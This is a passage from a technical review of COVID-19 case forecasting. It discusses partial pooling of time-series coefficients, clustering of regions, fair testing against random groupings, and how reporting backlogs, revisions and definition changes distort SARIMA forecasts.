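3. Subtract the average squared standard error from the variance to estimate $\tau^2$, using zero if the result is negative.
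4. Calculate $w$ and adjust each region's estimate.

Suppose the estimates in a group average 0.5 and have a standard deviation of 0.15. Subtracting the sampling variance gives $0.0225-0.0134=0.0091$, so $\tau$ is about 0.095 and $w$ is 0.40. A region with an estimate of 0.80 then gets a coefficient of 0.62.

The table compares the typical error in the coefficient for 20 independent regions with 56 days of data each. It assumes that the analyst knows $\tau$, so the figures for partial pooling are slightly optimistic.

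| Spread of true coefficients, $\tau$ | Separate | Full pooling | Partial pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.116 | 0.026 | 0.026 |
| 0.05 | 0.116 | 0.055 | 0.052 |
| 0.10 | 0.116 | 0.101 | 0.078 |
| 0.20 | 0.116 | 0.197 | 0.101 |

Economic forecasts show a similar pattern. *Forecasting with panel data* (Pesaran, Pick and Timmermann, 2024) compared these approaches for house prices in 362 US metropolitan areas and for 187 categories of consumer prices. For house prices, full pooling reduced the average squared error by 8% compared with separate models. For consumer prices, separate estimation gave the worst forecasts in 44% of categories and full pooling in 40%. Empirical Bayes, a form of partial pooling, was more accurate than separate estimation in 98% of categories and was never the worst. Full pooling is riskiest for series that differ most from the average, so it would also be risky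 for an unusual district in an otherwise uniform group.

Oliveira and Moral's forecasting model also uses partial pooling. The curve of $\phi_{it}$ over time has a part common to all countries and a deviation for each country, assumed to vary around zero. The model took about 14 hours to fit on a laptop, so partial pooling does not necessarily save computing time.

Better coefficients improve forecasts less than the table might suggest. In an AR(1) model with error variance $\sigma^2$, the uncertainty in a separately estimated coefficient adds about $\sigma^2/T$ to the squared error of a one-day forecast. With $T = 56$ days, this raises the squared error by 1.8% and the RMSE by 0.9%, which is the most that even perfect pooling could remove at that horizon. The increase in RMSE grows with the number of coefficients, to about 6% for seven, so pooling helps a long autoregression much more than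 a SARIMA model with two coefficients.

Pooling also does not remove bias that every region shares. When the mean has to be estimated too, each region's estimate of the AR(1) coefficient is biased downward by about $(1+3\phi)/T$, or 0.045 in the example.

Pooling coefficients across series can justify terms that sharing only the model orders cannot. For one of the previous section's simulated series, with coefficients of 0.8 and 0.1 and 100 values, adding the second term reduces $-2\log L$ by about 2 on average, which barely offsets AIC's penalty of 2. Summing AIC over 20 such series does not help, because the penalty grows as fast as the improvement. If the 20 series share the coefficient, however, the improvement is about 21 and the penalty is still 2.

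### Why common waves weaken the gain

The calculation so far assumed that the regions are independent, but neighbouring regions often have their waves at the same time. The same new variant, school holiday or reporting backlog affects many of them at once. Their estimates then tend to be wrong in the same direction, so averaging removes less of the error.

For AR(1) series with the same coefficient, suppose the daily errors of any two regions have a correlation of $\rho$. The variance of the pooled estimate is then approximately

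$$s^2\left[\frac{1}{N}+\left(1-\frac{1}{N}\right)\rho^2\right]$$

For a large group, this approaches $\rho^2s^2$ instead of zero. The condition for pooling to be better becomes $\tau<s\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$.

| Correlation between regions, $\rho$ | Independent regions that 20 are worth | Largest spread $\tau$ at which pooling helps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 0.116 |
| 0.5 | 3.5 | 0.100 |
| 0.8 | 1.5 | 0.069 |

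With a correlation of 0.8, twenty regions provide little more information about the coefficient than one or two. The table may even overstate this information, because it is based on a constant coefficient. If all regions pass their peak in the same week, a pooled model fitted before that week has no peak in its data.

This also affects general arguments for sharing. Montero-Manso and Hyndman derive a limit on how far the average forecast error can exceed the average error on the fitting data. If errors range from 0 to 1, then with probability $1-\delta$ the excess is below

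$$\sqrt{\frac{\log M+\log(2/\delta)}{2TN}}$$

where $M$ is the number of possible combinations of forecasting rules. Suppose 20 regions with 56 independent days each choose from 94 ready-made rules. If every region chooses its own rule, $M=94^{20}$ and the limit is 0.21 at 95% probability. If they all share one, $M=94$ and the limit is 0.06. These are worst-case limits, not expected errors, and the proof requires independent regions. The authors acknowledge that pooled models lose this guarantee when the series depend strongly on each other.

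Clustering curves date by date groups regions whose waves coincide, but these regions also add the least information to each other. Methods that allow time shifts, such as k-shape, or that count days from the start of each outbreak, as Michael and colleagues did, can group a region just entering a wave with others that have already been through one. Montero-Manso and Hyndman point out that a pooled model could be trained on data from epidemics decades apart or from different pathogens. Such data would be much closer to independent, but the coefficients might differ more.

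### How groups go out of date

Groups based on past epidemic curves can quickly become outdated. In *Global Short-Term Forecasting of Covid-19 Cases*, Oliveira and Moral (2020) grouped countries using data from 20 March to 19 May 2020. They found Russia most similar to Brazil, while Spain was in a group with France, Germany and Italy. Six months later, in a later version of the same study, they placed Russia with Spain and the United Kingdom. A model that kept sharing coefficients between Russia and Brazil into the autumn would have relied on a similarity that no longer existed.

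Regrouping the regions for each forecast keeps the groups current but makes the forecasts less stable. Suppose a region moves from a group with an AR(1) coefficient of 0.4 to one with 0.7. If its latest count is 20 above its mean, the next day's forecast rises from 8 to 14 above the mean, although the region's own data may hardly have changed. There are also about 581 million ways to divide 20 regions into three groups, so searching for the best fit can produce groups that reflect chance patterns in the latest few weeks.

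One way to soften the jumps is to give each region a probability of belonging to each group and average the groups' coefficients, weighted by those probabilities. With probabilities of 60% and 40%, the region in the example would get a coefficient of 0.52 and a forecast 10.4 above its mean. Michael and colleagues' method produces such probabilities, but they are likely to be close to 0 or 1 for most regions, because the model treats the days as independent and so exaggerates the evidence for each assignment.

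A fair test of the forecasts requires grouping regions using only data from before the forecast origin. Gohari and colleagues, for example, grouped countries using a full year of data from each, so no one could have used those groups to forecast that year. Fixed traits are known in advance, even if they carry less information about how the epidemic is developing.

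## Tests of forecasts made with clustered regions

Few studies have compared forecasts made using groups of regions with later counts. The study closest to the methods above applies SARIMA models to clusters of US counties.

### US counties grouped by demography and economy

In *Integrating County-Level Socioeconomic Data for COVID-19 Forecasting in the United States*, Lucic, Ghazzai and colleagues (2021) argue that similar populations should have similar epidemics, wherever they are. Los Angeles County, for example, probably has more in common with Manhattan than with Imperial County, which is agricultural but much closer. The features they used to cluster counties include share of state and national economic output, population density, average age, and sex and ethnic composition. They rescaled each feature to run from 0 to 1 and replaced correlated features with principal components, which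 are uncorrelated combinations of the originals, keeping 99.5% of the variance. They then ran k-means with 2 to 20 groups and chose nine.

The groups are not very distinct. The average silhouette score is about 0.35, and three groups contain counties that are closer to another group than to their own. The paper says geography played no part in the clustering, but its list of features includes latitude and longitude, which may explain why many groups are concentrated in one part of the country.

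Lucic and colleagues added up the cases and deaths in each group and converted them to daily numbers per 100,000 people. For cases they used SARIMA$(0,1,1)(0,1,1)_7$, the model from the worked forecast. For deaths they used SARIMA$(1,0,0)(0,1,1)_7$ with cases from 14 days earlier as an external regressor. They fitted each model to 56 days of data, forecast the next 28 days and scored the first seven. They repeated this for 16 windows, each starting two weeks after the last.

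These windows span 273 days, but the stated data cover only about 215, from late March to late October 2020. The series probably began in January. The earliest windows would then contain almost no cases or deaths, which would also explain why the smallest fitting error is zero for cases in one group and for deaths in several. The average errors therefore probably include some weeks with almost nothing to forecast.

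The baseline was a seasonal random walk, SARIMA$(0,1,0)(0,1,0)_7$, which has no coefficients to estimate. It forecasts each day of the coming week by taking the count from seven days earlier and adding the latest week-on-week change. In the worked forecast, Monday's 120 cases were 30 more than the previous Monday's, so the baseline would add 30 to each of the past seven days' counts.

| Group of counties | Population (millions) | Case MAE, SARIMA | Case MAE, baseline | SARIMA's death MAE relative to baseline |
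|---|---|---|---|---|
| White majority | 79.4 | 1.18 | 1.16 | +3% |
| White majority, small Black minority | 62.1 | 1.52 | 1.55 | −6% |
| White majority, larger Black minority | 32.6 | 2.16 | 2.13 | +0.3% |
| Latino majority | 20.9 | 3.50 | 4.80 | −22% |
| Hawaii | 1.2 | 1.55 | 2.44 | −4% |
| White majority, large Latino minority | 30.5 | 2.38 | 2.52 | −23% |
| Native American majority | 0.8 | 6.37 | 9.66 | −30% |
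| Large, diverse metropolitan areas | 81.9 | 1.99 | 2.37 | −12% |
| Black majority | 10.5 | 3.37 | 3.78 | −5% |

SARIMA had the lower average error in seven of nine groups, for both cases and deaths. Its population-weighted error for cases was about 10% lower. If the two models were equally good and the groups were independent, SARIMA would still have the lower average error in at least seven groups about 9% of the time.

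Some of the larger gains also come mostly from a single window. In Hawaii, the baseline had an MAE of 14.8 in its worst window, while SARIMA's MAE never exceeded 4.5. That window accounts for at least 71% of SARIMA's average advantage there. In the Latino-majority group, a single window accounts for at least 65%.

The baseline is also easy to beat when daily counts are noisy, because one unusual day shifts the forecast for the whole week. If counts vary independently around a stable weekly pattern, the baseline's typical error on the first six days is 41% larger than that of the seasonal naïve forecast. The seasonal naïve forecast would have been a useful second baseline, although it does worse when cases are rising or falling quickly.

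Both models used the same grouped data, so comparing them cannot show whether grouping the counties helped. The comparison does show that estimating two smoothing coefficients usually gave better forecasts of cases than setting both to zero. For deaths, the models also differ in their differencing and in their use of earlier cases, so the source of any improvement is even less clear.

Clustering did not change the orders either. All nine groups have the same orders for cases and the same orders for deaths, although the paper describes its models as custom-made for each group. Only the data and the estimated coefficients differ. For cases, the residuals passed a Ljung-Box test at lag 14 in 116 of 144 group-windows, but in only 8 of 16 windows for the Latino-majority group, which would have been the obvious group to try different orders on.

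### From groups to the nation and to single counties

Lucic and colleagues also combined the nine forecasts into a national one and compared it with a single model of national counts. They did this only for the last window:

| Error over seven days, per 100,000 people | Combined groups | National model |
|---|---|---|
| Cases, MAE | 1.114 | 1.144 |
| Cases, average underestimate | 0.975 | 0.585 |
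| Deaths, MAE | 0.018 | 0.056 |

The MAEs for cases differ by about 95 a day across the whole country. The combined forecast was also more biased, because nearly all its errors went in the same direction. The improvement for deaths is much larger, from about 180 a day to under 60, but one week is too short to tell whether it would last.

One should expect a small difference for cases. A SARIMA forecast is a weighted sum of past counts, and the weights depend only on the orders and coefficients. If all nine groups had the same coefficients as the national model, their forecasts would add up exactly to the national forecast. Any difference must therefore come from differences between the estimated coefficients, regardless of how well the groups match real epidemic patterns.

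Clustering is mainly meant to improve forecasts for small areas, whose own data are noisy, so it should help less with a national total. Lucic and colleagues made county forecasts by applying each group's fitted model to its counties, and drew a risk map from the fourth week of the forecast. They note that the map correctly showed high risk in the Dakotas before the winter wave. They did not score the county forecasts or fit separate county models for comparison.

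A group's coefficients can also suit its counties poorly, because a summed series is much less noisy, relative to its size, than its parts. Suppose 20 counties of equal size share the same trend but have independent daily noise, with no weekly cycle. If the daily changes in the trend have a tenth of the variance of one county's noise, the best forecast for that county carries forward 27% of each forecast error, which corresponds to a moving-average coefficient of −0.73. Averaging the 20 counties cuts the noise variance to a twentieth, so the best forecast for the average carries forward 73%, and the coefficient is −0.27. A county forecast that used the group's coefficient would react far too strongly to random daily variation. Pooling the likelihoods of the separate county series avoids this problem.

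Summing may also hide opposite trends in this grouping, because a group of metropolitan counties from across the country adds together epidemics as different as those in New York and California. By spring 2020, New York's epidemic was already so much larger than California's that Michael and colleagues put the two states in different groups.

### Groups based on continents or expert ratings

Two other studies grouped whole countries. Hernandez-Matamoros, Fujita and colleagues (2020), in *Forecasting of COVID19 per regions using ARIMA models and polynomial functions*, divided 145 countries into six regions, roughly the continents. Unlike the county study, this one tried to share information about the orders themselves:

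1. For each country, they took cumulative confirmed cases up to 25 April 2020 and chose the ARIMA orders with the lowest RMSE on the last 10% of days.
2. For each region, they fitted polynomial curves that predict $p$, $d$ and $q$ from a country's case numbers and population.
3. They used the curves and the case numbers on 11 May to calculate new orders for each country, and forecast cases from 12 to 28 May.

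Using a polynomial to set ARIMA orders from case totals would avoid a separate search for each country, but orders are poorly suited to curve fitting. Models with quite different orders can give nearly the same forecasts, so much of the variation in orders between countries is likely to be noise. A polynomial also implies that the orders of a country's model should change as its case total grows, even if the day-to-day behaviour of the series stays the same.

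The paper reports an average RMSE of 144.81 cases. For the individual country models, it reports an average of 640.61 across the 13 North American countries, the highest of any region. Such averages mostly reflect outbreak size.

Errors were higher when the forecasts used the regional curves instead of orders chosen for each country. Hernandez-Matamoros and colleagues attribute the increase to the later forecast dates and to changes in government restrictions. They may be right, but they changed the dates and the method at the same time. To separate the two effects, they would have needed to forecast the same days in May with each country's own orders.

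In *Short-Term Covid-19 Incidence Prediction in Countries Using Clustering and Regression Analysis*, Aleskerov, Demin and colleagues grouped countries by level of education, the restrictions in force, and expert ratings of how law-abiding the population is. They then used regression to predict short-term case numbers and compared the models for 2020 and 2022.

Comparing group regressions with a regression for all countries by their $R^2$, the share of the variance that they explain, can make grouping look better than it is. A higher $R^2$ doesn't necessarily mean a smaller error, because $R^2$ also depends on how much the outcomes vary. For example, a mean squared error of 9 gives an $R^2$ of 0.91 if the outcomes have a variance of 100, but 0.68 if the variance is 28. A fair comparison would apply both regressions to the same group of countries and compare their errors.

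A regression on a small group can also have a high $R^2$ by chance if it is scored on the same data used to fit it. Suppose a group has eight countries and the regression uses the previous five weeks' cases and a constant. If the five lags were pure noise, $R^2$ would average 5/7, or 0.71, with one observation per country, and 5/31, or 0.16, with four weekly observations per country. A high $R^2$ within a small group is therefore weak evidence for clustering unless it comes from weeks not used to fit the regression.

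### Neural networks trained on groups of counties

Wang, Adiga and colleagues (2020), in *Examining Deep Learning Models with Multiple Data Sources for COVID-19 Forecasting*, trained some recurrent neural networks on a single US county and others on a group of counties, and compared both with the naïve forecast. Recurrent neural networks read a series step by step and carry information from each step to the next. The SARIMA study did not make this kind of comparison.

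Their data covered 2,952 counties over 25 weeks, from early March to late August 2020. They grouped counties by state or used k-means, a version of k-means for time series, or k-shape to form 50 clusters with similar case curves. Each week from late May, they used earlier data to cluster the counties and train the models, then forecast the next four weeks.

| County RMSE, weekly cases | 1 week | 2 weeks | 3 weeks | 4 weeks |
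|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate network for each county | 65 | 79 | 95 | 109 |
| Networks trained on groups (average of four methods) | 72 | 91 | 103 | 117 |
| Naïve forecast | 37 | 48 | 60 | 71 |

On average, training on groups made the forecasts 7% to 15% worse, but the results varied by grouping method. Groups based on states gave better forecasts than separate networks at one and two weeks ahead, and k-shape gave the best forecasts at three and four weeks ahead. The two versions of k-means did worse. Wang and colleagues suggest that counties in the same state share local conditions that matter in the short term, while k-shape finds counties in other states with similar longer trends.

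Sharing data within clusters should have helped a great deal here. For the first forecast, each county had 11 weeks of data, which gives only eight examples of three weeks followed by a fourth to train a network with about 3,700 weights. An average cluster of 59 counties provides about 470 examples, which is still few for such a model but far more than eight. The weak results suggest that many clusters combined counties that did not behave alike, or that the network was too complex even with the extra data.

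The naïve forecast beat both averages by a wide margin at every horizon, so a health department would have had little reason to use forecasts from either the grouped or the separate networks. A study without a simple baseline could have reported a gain from state-based groups and missed that both kinds of network did worse than the naïve forecast.

Wang and colleagues also combined all their networks, including the clustered ones. The combination had an RMSE of 62 four weeks ahead, compared with 71 for the naïve forecast. But they weighted the networks for each week using the other weeks from the same county, apparently including later weeks that a real forecaster would not have had. They also report no combination without the clustered networks, so the contribution of those networks is unknown.

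### Borrowing history from countries hit earlier

Countries with earlier outbreaks can provide information that a region's own history does not yet contain. Markevičiūtė, Bernatavičienė and colleagues (2022) tested this for Lithuania in *Attention-Based and Time Series Models for Short-Term Forecasting of COVID-19 Spread*. For the first wave, they compared countries by days since the first confirmed case rather than by calendar date. For the second wave, they counted from the day a country reached three new cases per 100,000 people.

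One study described each country by 35 days of cumulative cases, deaths and recoveries, plus its population density. It grouped the countries with a self-organising map, a neural network that places similar items close together on a grid, and selected the six most similar to Lithuania. For each of the six, it fitted a regression of Lithuania's cases on that country's cases, with an autoregressive moving-average model for the remaining errors. The final forecast was the average of the six regressions' forecasts.

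For comparison, they fitted a non-seasonal ARIMA model to Lithuania's own cumulative cases and chose new orders every day with the automatic search. They tested 156 daily forecast origins, each with a 35-day fitting window and forecasts for the next five days. In the first wave, neither method was clearly more accurate. In the second, the borrowed history did slightly worse. The prediction intervals differed more:

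| Outcomes inside the 95% interval | ARIMA on Lithuania's data | Six similar countries |
|---|---|---|
| First wave, 1 day ahead | 93% | 96% |
| First wave, 5 days ahead | 89% | 97% |
| Second wave, 1 day ahead | 86% | 81% |
| Second wave, 5 days ahead | 83% | 70% |

In the first wave, the intervals from similar countries contained a share of outcomes closer to the intended 95%, possibly only because they were wider. The paper does not report their width or a score that accounts for it, such as the weighted interval score (WIS). In the second wave, almost a third of outcomes five days ahead fell outside these intervals.

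Markevičiūtė and colleagues attribute the weaker second-wave results to greater differences between countries in the autumn. The lists of similar countries support this. Four of the six countries stayed on the list from March to June, but of the six listed for September, only Romania was still listed in October and only Croatia in January.

The method also had less extra history than its design suggests, because some of the similar countries were only slightly ahead of Lithuania and the researchers had to extend their series with ARIMA forecasts. The Lithuanian forecast therefore contained the errors of those forecasts as well as its own. Regression intervals usually leave out errors in the regressor, which may be one reason the second-wave intervals were too narrow.

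Cumulative counts also make the matching less reliable. Any two cumulative series rise over time, so they correlate strongly even if new cases are increasing in one country and falling in the other. The researchers included population density because they expected faster spread in dense countries, but it was one of 106 features and could hardly affect the groups.

### Sharing across all regions

Forecasts do not always require regions to be grouped. *Flusion* (2024), a system for forecasting weekly influenza hospital admissions in the United States, shares information across all locations. One of its three component models is an autoregression with eight weekly lags and a variable that marks the weeks around Christmas. This model uses the same coefficients for all locations but a separate error variance for each, because small states have much noisier data.

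The model has 24 coefficients, and the developers judged that a single past season from one location would probably provide too little data to estimate them. Pooling locations should help most in this situation. The developers first put the locations on a common scale by converting admissions to rates, taking fourth roots, and standardising each series. In a separate experiment, models fitted to each location on its own did worse than one joint model.

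Pooling forecast errors across locations worked less well. In the first week of the season, *Flusion* also included a model that built its intervals from past errors in all locations and data sources. The developers dropped it because its intervals seemed too wide, but did not test this formally. A state with stable data would have received intervals based partly on errors from much noisier places.

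A region's model can also use data from its own set of similar regions instead of a fixed group. *Combining digital data streams and epidemic networks for real time outbreak detection* (2025) links US regions whose epidemics behave alike. Among the 50 largest cities, only 36.2% of the links connect places within 150 miles of each other. When k-means was used to divide the network into ten groups, the area from Washington, D.C. to Boston formed one group, while Wisconsin, Illinois and Indiana each contained parts of at least four, so state borders would be a poor basis for grouping regions in much of the Midwest.

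Combining data from linked regions reduced noise and improved outbreak detection. Detecting an outbreak is easier than forecasting case numbers, since it only requires recognising that cases have started to rise. Still, the result is encouraging for regions whose own data are too noisy to show a change quickly.

### Real clusters against random ones

The strongest challenge to clustering comes from outside epidemic forecasting. In *Constructing hierarchical time series through clustering*, Zhang, Panagiotelis and Li (2024) studied forecasts at several levels, such as regions, groups of regions and a national total. Separate forecasts for these levels rarely add up, so a step called reconciliation adjusts them until they do.

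Suppose the forecasts for two districts are 40 and 50 cases, but the forecast for their total is 100. If all three are equally reliable, the smallest adjustment (measured by the sum of squares) that makes the districts sum to the total raises each district by 3.3 and lowers the total by 3.3, giving 43.3, 53.3 and 96.7. Adding forecasts for groups of regions often improves accuracy because it gives the method more information to combine.

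Zhang and colleagues tested 12 ways of forming such groups on Australian tourism data and US deaths by cause. They varied the clustering algorithm, the distance measure, and whether they compared the series themselves, their forecast errors or summary features. Adding groups gave better forecasts than using only the individual series and the total.

They then assigned the series to groups at random, keeping the number and sizes of the groups the same. The forecasts were about as accurate as before, so the gain came from having extra forecasts to combine rather than from putting similar series together. They also tested simulated data, in case the real data contained no clear clusters. The study mainly used exponential smoothing, but the conclusions were much the same with ARIMA.

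Similarity could still help when regions share coefficients. In reconciliation, each series has its own model, so a badly chosen group does less harm than it would if all its members had to use the same coefficients. But the result shows that a study without random groups can easily credit clustering with a gain that any grouping would have produced. None of the COVID-19 studies above included this control. Averaging the forecasts from several different groupings gave better results than any single clustering method, and is a practical alternative to searching for the best one.

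### Designing a fair test

A fair test has to separate the effect of similarity from the effects of sharing in general. For SARIMA models, it could use the following procedure at each forecast origin:

1. Form the groups using only data that were available on that day.
2. Forecast every region with its own model, with one model shared by all regions, and with models shared within the groups. Use the same orders throughout, so that only the sharing changes.
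3. Shuffle the regions among groups of the same sizes and forecast again. Repeat this many times.
4. Score all the forecasts on the same later days, along with the seasonal naïve forecast.

The table shows invented results for a test with 99 random groupings.

| Forecast | Average MAE |
|---|---|
| Seasonal naïve | 21.5 |
| Separate model for each region | 20.0 |
| One model for all regions | 19.0 |
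| Random groups, average | 18.6 |
| Real groups | 18.4 |

Random groups produce 1.4 of the 1.6-case reduction, so only 0.2 cases come from grouping similar regions. A study that compared real groups only with separate models would attribute the whole reduction, an 8% improvement, to clustering. If 30 of the 99 random groupings do at least as well as the real one, the probability of such a result by chance is (30 + 1) / (99 + 1), or 31%. A single model for all regions or an average over several groupings would then be the sensible choice, since neither depends on finding the right clusters.

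Testing random groups is practical if each group shares one summed series. With ten groups, separate series for cases and deaths, and 6 seconds per fit, 99 shuffles take about 3.3 hours per forecast origin. Sharing coefficients takes longer because the software must process every region's series. For 300 districts, 99 shuffles would take roughly four days, so a researcher might use fewer shuffles or a faster autoregression.

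Scores should cover individual regions, because large regional errors can cancel out in the national total. MASE divides each region's error by that of a naïve forecast, which stops populous regions from dominating the average. Regions with hardly any cases need separate treatment because their naïve error may be close to zero.

The number of regions is a poor guide to how reliable the result is. If the differences in accuracy between two methods have a correlation of 0.5 across regions, 300 districts provide about as much evidence as two independent ones. Adding forecast origins helps more than adding regions. Suppose clustering reduces the error by 3% on average, but the difference varies between origins with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. Distinguishing this gain from zero at the 5% level takes about 43 independent origins, or 20 months of forecasts made every two weeks.

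All choices that depend on the data, including the number of groups, the scaling of features and the model orders, should be made within each window. The US county study partly meets this condition, because its population and economic data date from before the pandemic. Wang and colleagues meet it for their clusters by using only the training part of each curve. Case counts need the same care, because health authorities often revise them weeks later. A test on the revised counts gives every method cleaner data than a forecaster had at the time, and may favour methods that react strongly to the latest count.

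## How reporting errors and delays distort the forecasts

A SARIMA model cannot distinguish a change in the epidemic from a change in how an authority reports it. Reporting errors and delays that repeat every week do little harm because the model's seasonal terms account for them. Irregular ones do far more harm, especially in the last few days before the forecast starts.

### The weekly cycle and holidays

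In 2020, researchers disagreed about whether the weekly cycle in COVID-19 counts was real. A real cycle could arise if, for example, people infected more relatives at weekends or hospitals provided worse care then. Deaths in the United Kingdom are a good test because the country published them by both date of report and date of death. In *Identification and attribution of weekly periodic biases in global epidemiological time series*, Gallagher, Creswell and colleagues (2025) compared each day's deaths with the average of the seven days around it. Deaths by date of report differed strongly between days of the week, but deaths by date of death showed no significant difference (p = 0.42).

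The weekly cycle in reported cases mostly follows the number of tests. Bergman, Sella and colleagues (2020), in *Oscillations in U.S. COVID-19 Incidence and Mortality Data*, found that New York City carried out the fewest tests on Sundays and the most on Wednesdays and Thursdays. Tests and positive results, each measured relative to its seven-day average, had a correlation of 0.96. But *Periodic Oscillations in Daily Reported Infections and Deaths for Coronavirus Disease 2019* reports that the share of positive tests also rises and falls, which could mean more transmission on certain days. Bergman and colleagues found no clear weekly cycle in that share in New York City or Los Angeles, however, so the evidence for a weekly cycle of infection is weak.

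The cause of the weekly cycle hardly matters to the forecast as long as the cycle stays the same, but in practice it changes slowly. *Critical Periods, Critical Time Points and Day-of-the-Week Effects in COVID-19 Surveillance Data* covers Middlesex County, Massachusetts, where weekdays had 2.5 to 2.9 times as many reported tests as Sundays in a strict phase of restrictions and 1.7 to 2.2 times as many in a looser one. With $\Theta=-0.6$, a SARIMA forecast takes 78% of its weekly pattern from the last three weeks, so it can follow such gradual changes.

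Holidays are harder to handle because they break the weekly pattern for only one week. Suppose offices close on a Monday, leave 600 cases unreported and add them to Tuesday's count. With the coefficients of the worked forecast, $\theta=-0.5$ and $\Theta=-0.6$, the forecasts for Wednesday to Sunday are 150 too high. The forecast for the next Monday is 90 too low and the one for the next Tuesday is 390 too high, because the model carries 40% of the holiday pattern into the following week. An external regressor that marks the two days prevents these errors. Forecasting the next holiday also requires earlier holidays in the data, and eight weeks of counts may contain none.

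### Backlogs released in one day

In autumn 2020, a spreadsheet in England reached its maximum size and stopped passing on new results. The daily figures omitted 15,841 cases between 25 September and 2 October (Public Health England, 2020). The government added these cases to the figures for 3 and 4 October, and the published daily count rose from 6,968 on 2 October to 22,961 on 4 October (Strathspey Herald, *Failure to record thousands of confirmed Covid-19 cases branded shambolic*).

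A backlog distorts forecasts before and after it is reported. The figure for 2 October was missing 4,786 cases, 41% of the true number. With the same coefficients as above, that shortfall alone would have lowered each of the next six daily forecasts by about 2,400.

To see the effect of the release, suppose the last observed day contains 1,000 cases that belong to earlier days, and ignore the small gaps they left there. The forecast error on that day is then 1,000 higher, and the psi weights determine how much of it enters each later forecast:

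$$\psi_1=\dots=\psi_6=1+\theta=0.5$$

$$\psi_7=(1+\theta)+(1+\Theta)=0.9$$

$$\psi_8=\dots=\psi_{13}=(1+\theta)(2+\Theta)=0.7$$

The table compares the result with two simpler forecasts.

| Increase in the forecast | Days 1–6, each | Day 7 | Days 8–13, each | Total, first week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SARIMA$(0,1,1)(0,1,1)_7$ | 500 | 900 | 700 | 3,900 |
| Seasonal random walk | 1,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 8,000 |
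| Seasonal naïve | 0 | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |

One backlog of 1,000 cases therefore adds 3,900 cases to the SARIMA forecast for the coming week. The seasonal random walk's error is twice as large because it has no moving-average terms to reduce the effect of an unexpected value. The study of US county clusters used this model as its baseline, so a single backlog could account for some of the baseline's worst windows. The seasonal naïve forecast repeats the backlog once a week and is otherwise unaffected.

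A backlog in the middle of the fitting period also widens the prediction intervals. Suppose the one-day forecast errors in a 56-day series normally have a standard deviation of 50 cases. If the coefficients stay the same, a backlog of 1,000 cases raises the estimated standard deviation to about 190, which makes every interval nearly four times as wide.

### Recent counts that are still incomplete

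Some series date a case by when the person took the test instead of when the authority reported it. According to the John O'Groat Journal's *What the daily figures on new Covid-19 cases do and don't tell*, the seven-day average for 1 October 2020 was 8,688 cases by test date but 6,260 by report date. Dating by test avoids the reporting delay, but the counts for the latest days are incomplete until the remaining results arrive.

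Tang, Rumack and colleagues (2025), in *Real-time forecasting of data revisions in epidemic surveillance streams*, measured how quickly epidemic figures become complete. In Massachusetts, over 90% of confirmed cases appeared within seven days, but the figure available one day after a given date differed from the one published two weeks after that date by a factor of about 13 on average.

Suppose a region has a steady 1,000 cases a day by test date, but the counts for the latest three days are only 95%, 85% and 60% complete, from oldest to newest. The SARIMA forecasts are then 244 cases too low for each of the next four days and 404 too low on the seventh, so a stable epidemic appears to be shrinking. The same error recurs in every new forecast.

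Revisions can also lower the first figures. *An open repository of real-time COVID-19 indicators* uses insurance claims to estimate the share of doctor visits with COVID-like symptoms. In June 2020, the first estimates tended to be too high in Arizona and too low in New York. Estimates from such data typically took about 30 days to come within 5% of their final values.

Most revisions are harmless, and a few large ones cause most of the distortion. *Curating a COVID-19 data repository and forecasting county-level death counts* (2020) reports 2,100 revisions to death counts in US counties. Only 582 changed a count by more than two deaths, and 61 changed it by more than 200. Of those 61, 57 increased the count. The study's forecasts could become unstable for a few days after a large upward revision.

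### Changes in testing and definitions

A change in who gets tested can permanently shift the counts, and a new definition can too. *Asymptotic estimates of SARS-CoV-2 infection counts and their sensitivity to stochastic perturbation* gives the example of Italy, which announced on 26 February 2020 that it would no longer test contacts of confirmed cases unless they had symptoms. *Interval forecasts of weekly incident and cumulative COVID-19 mortality* notes a sharp drop in West Virginia's death counts in May 2021 and suggests that the state may have redefined a COVID-19 death.

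On the day of the change, a lasting shift and a backlog look the same in the data. Adding half of the unexpected change to the next forecast is a compromise between treating it as lasting and treating it as temporary. The table shows the one-day-ahead forecast errors (forecast minus actual count) if the counts jump by 1,000 and nothing else happens.

| Days after the jump | One-day backlog | Lasting rise |
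|---|---|---|
| 1 | +500 | −500 |
| 2 | +250 | −250 |
| 3 | +125 | −125 |
| 6 | +16 | −16 |
| 7 | +408 | +392 |
| 8 | −196 | +196 |

The errors almost disappear within six days and then return on the seventh, because the model treats part of the jump as a day-of-the-week effect. An analyst who checks the forecasts for only a few days after a reporting change would miss their return.

If the date of a reporting change is known, a regressor that is 0 before it and 1 afterwards can account for the resulting shift in the counts. Gradual changes have no such date. As home tests spread, for example, fewer infections reached the official counts, and a model fitted to those counts would have projected the apparent decline forward. *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* (Lopez, Cramer and colleagues, 2024) lists home testing and differing case definitions among the factors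 that may have affected forecast accuracy.

### Negative corrections and the end of daily reports

Washington State changed its protocol for deaths in mid-June 2020, and *Measuring the Change in European and US COVID-19 Death Rates* (2020) found occasional negative daily counts there through July. A correction of −300 on the last observed day has the opposite effect of a backlog, lowering the next six forecasts by 150 each and the seventh by 270. In a small region, this may push the forecasts below zero.

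A daily count can be negative when the authority withdraws cases it reported earlier, and a negative count has no logarithm. Replacing it with zero lets the model run but leaves the total too high, because the withdrawn cases remain in the earlier counts. Gallagher and colleagues excluded negative counts from their analysis. In a SARIMA model, the analyst should mark such a day as missing instead of deleting its row, because deletion would shift every later day by one position in the weekly cycle.

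Many authorities eventually stopped reporting every day. Massachusetts, for example, switched to weekly updates after 8 July 2022. Suppose a region with 100 cases a day starts publishing a weekly total, and the database records six zeros followed by 700. By the seventh day, the SARIMA forecast has fallen to about 2 cases. After a few weeks, the seasonal terms would reproduce the pattern of zeros and spikes, but the series would contain only one real observation a week, so it is sensible to switch to a weekly model.

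### Why small counts fit the model badly

In the data that Zhao and colleagues used, Hawaii's daily deaths have a mean of 1.19, a median of 0 and a maximum of 59. Their skewness is 12.6, compared with zero for a symmetric distribution. A normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation (3.4) would put 36% of days below zero deaths and 95% of days between −5.4 and 7.8.

The day with 59 deaths accounts for about 70% of the variance over roughly 418 days. Those deaths were probably a batch of delayed reports, since the state had no deaths on most days. Small regions are therefore especially vulnerable to backlogs, because one correction can outweigh more than a year of ordinary variation.

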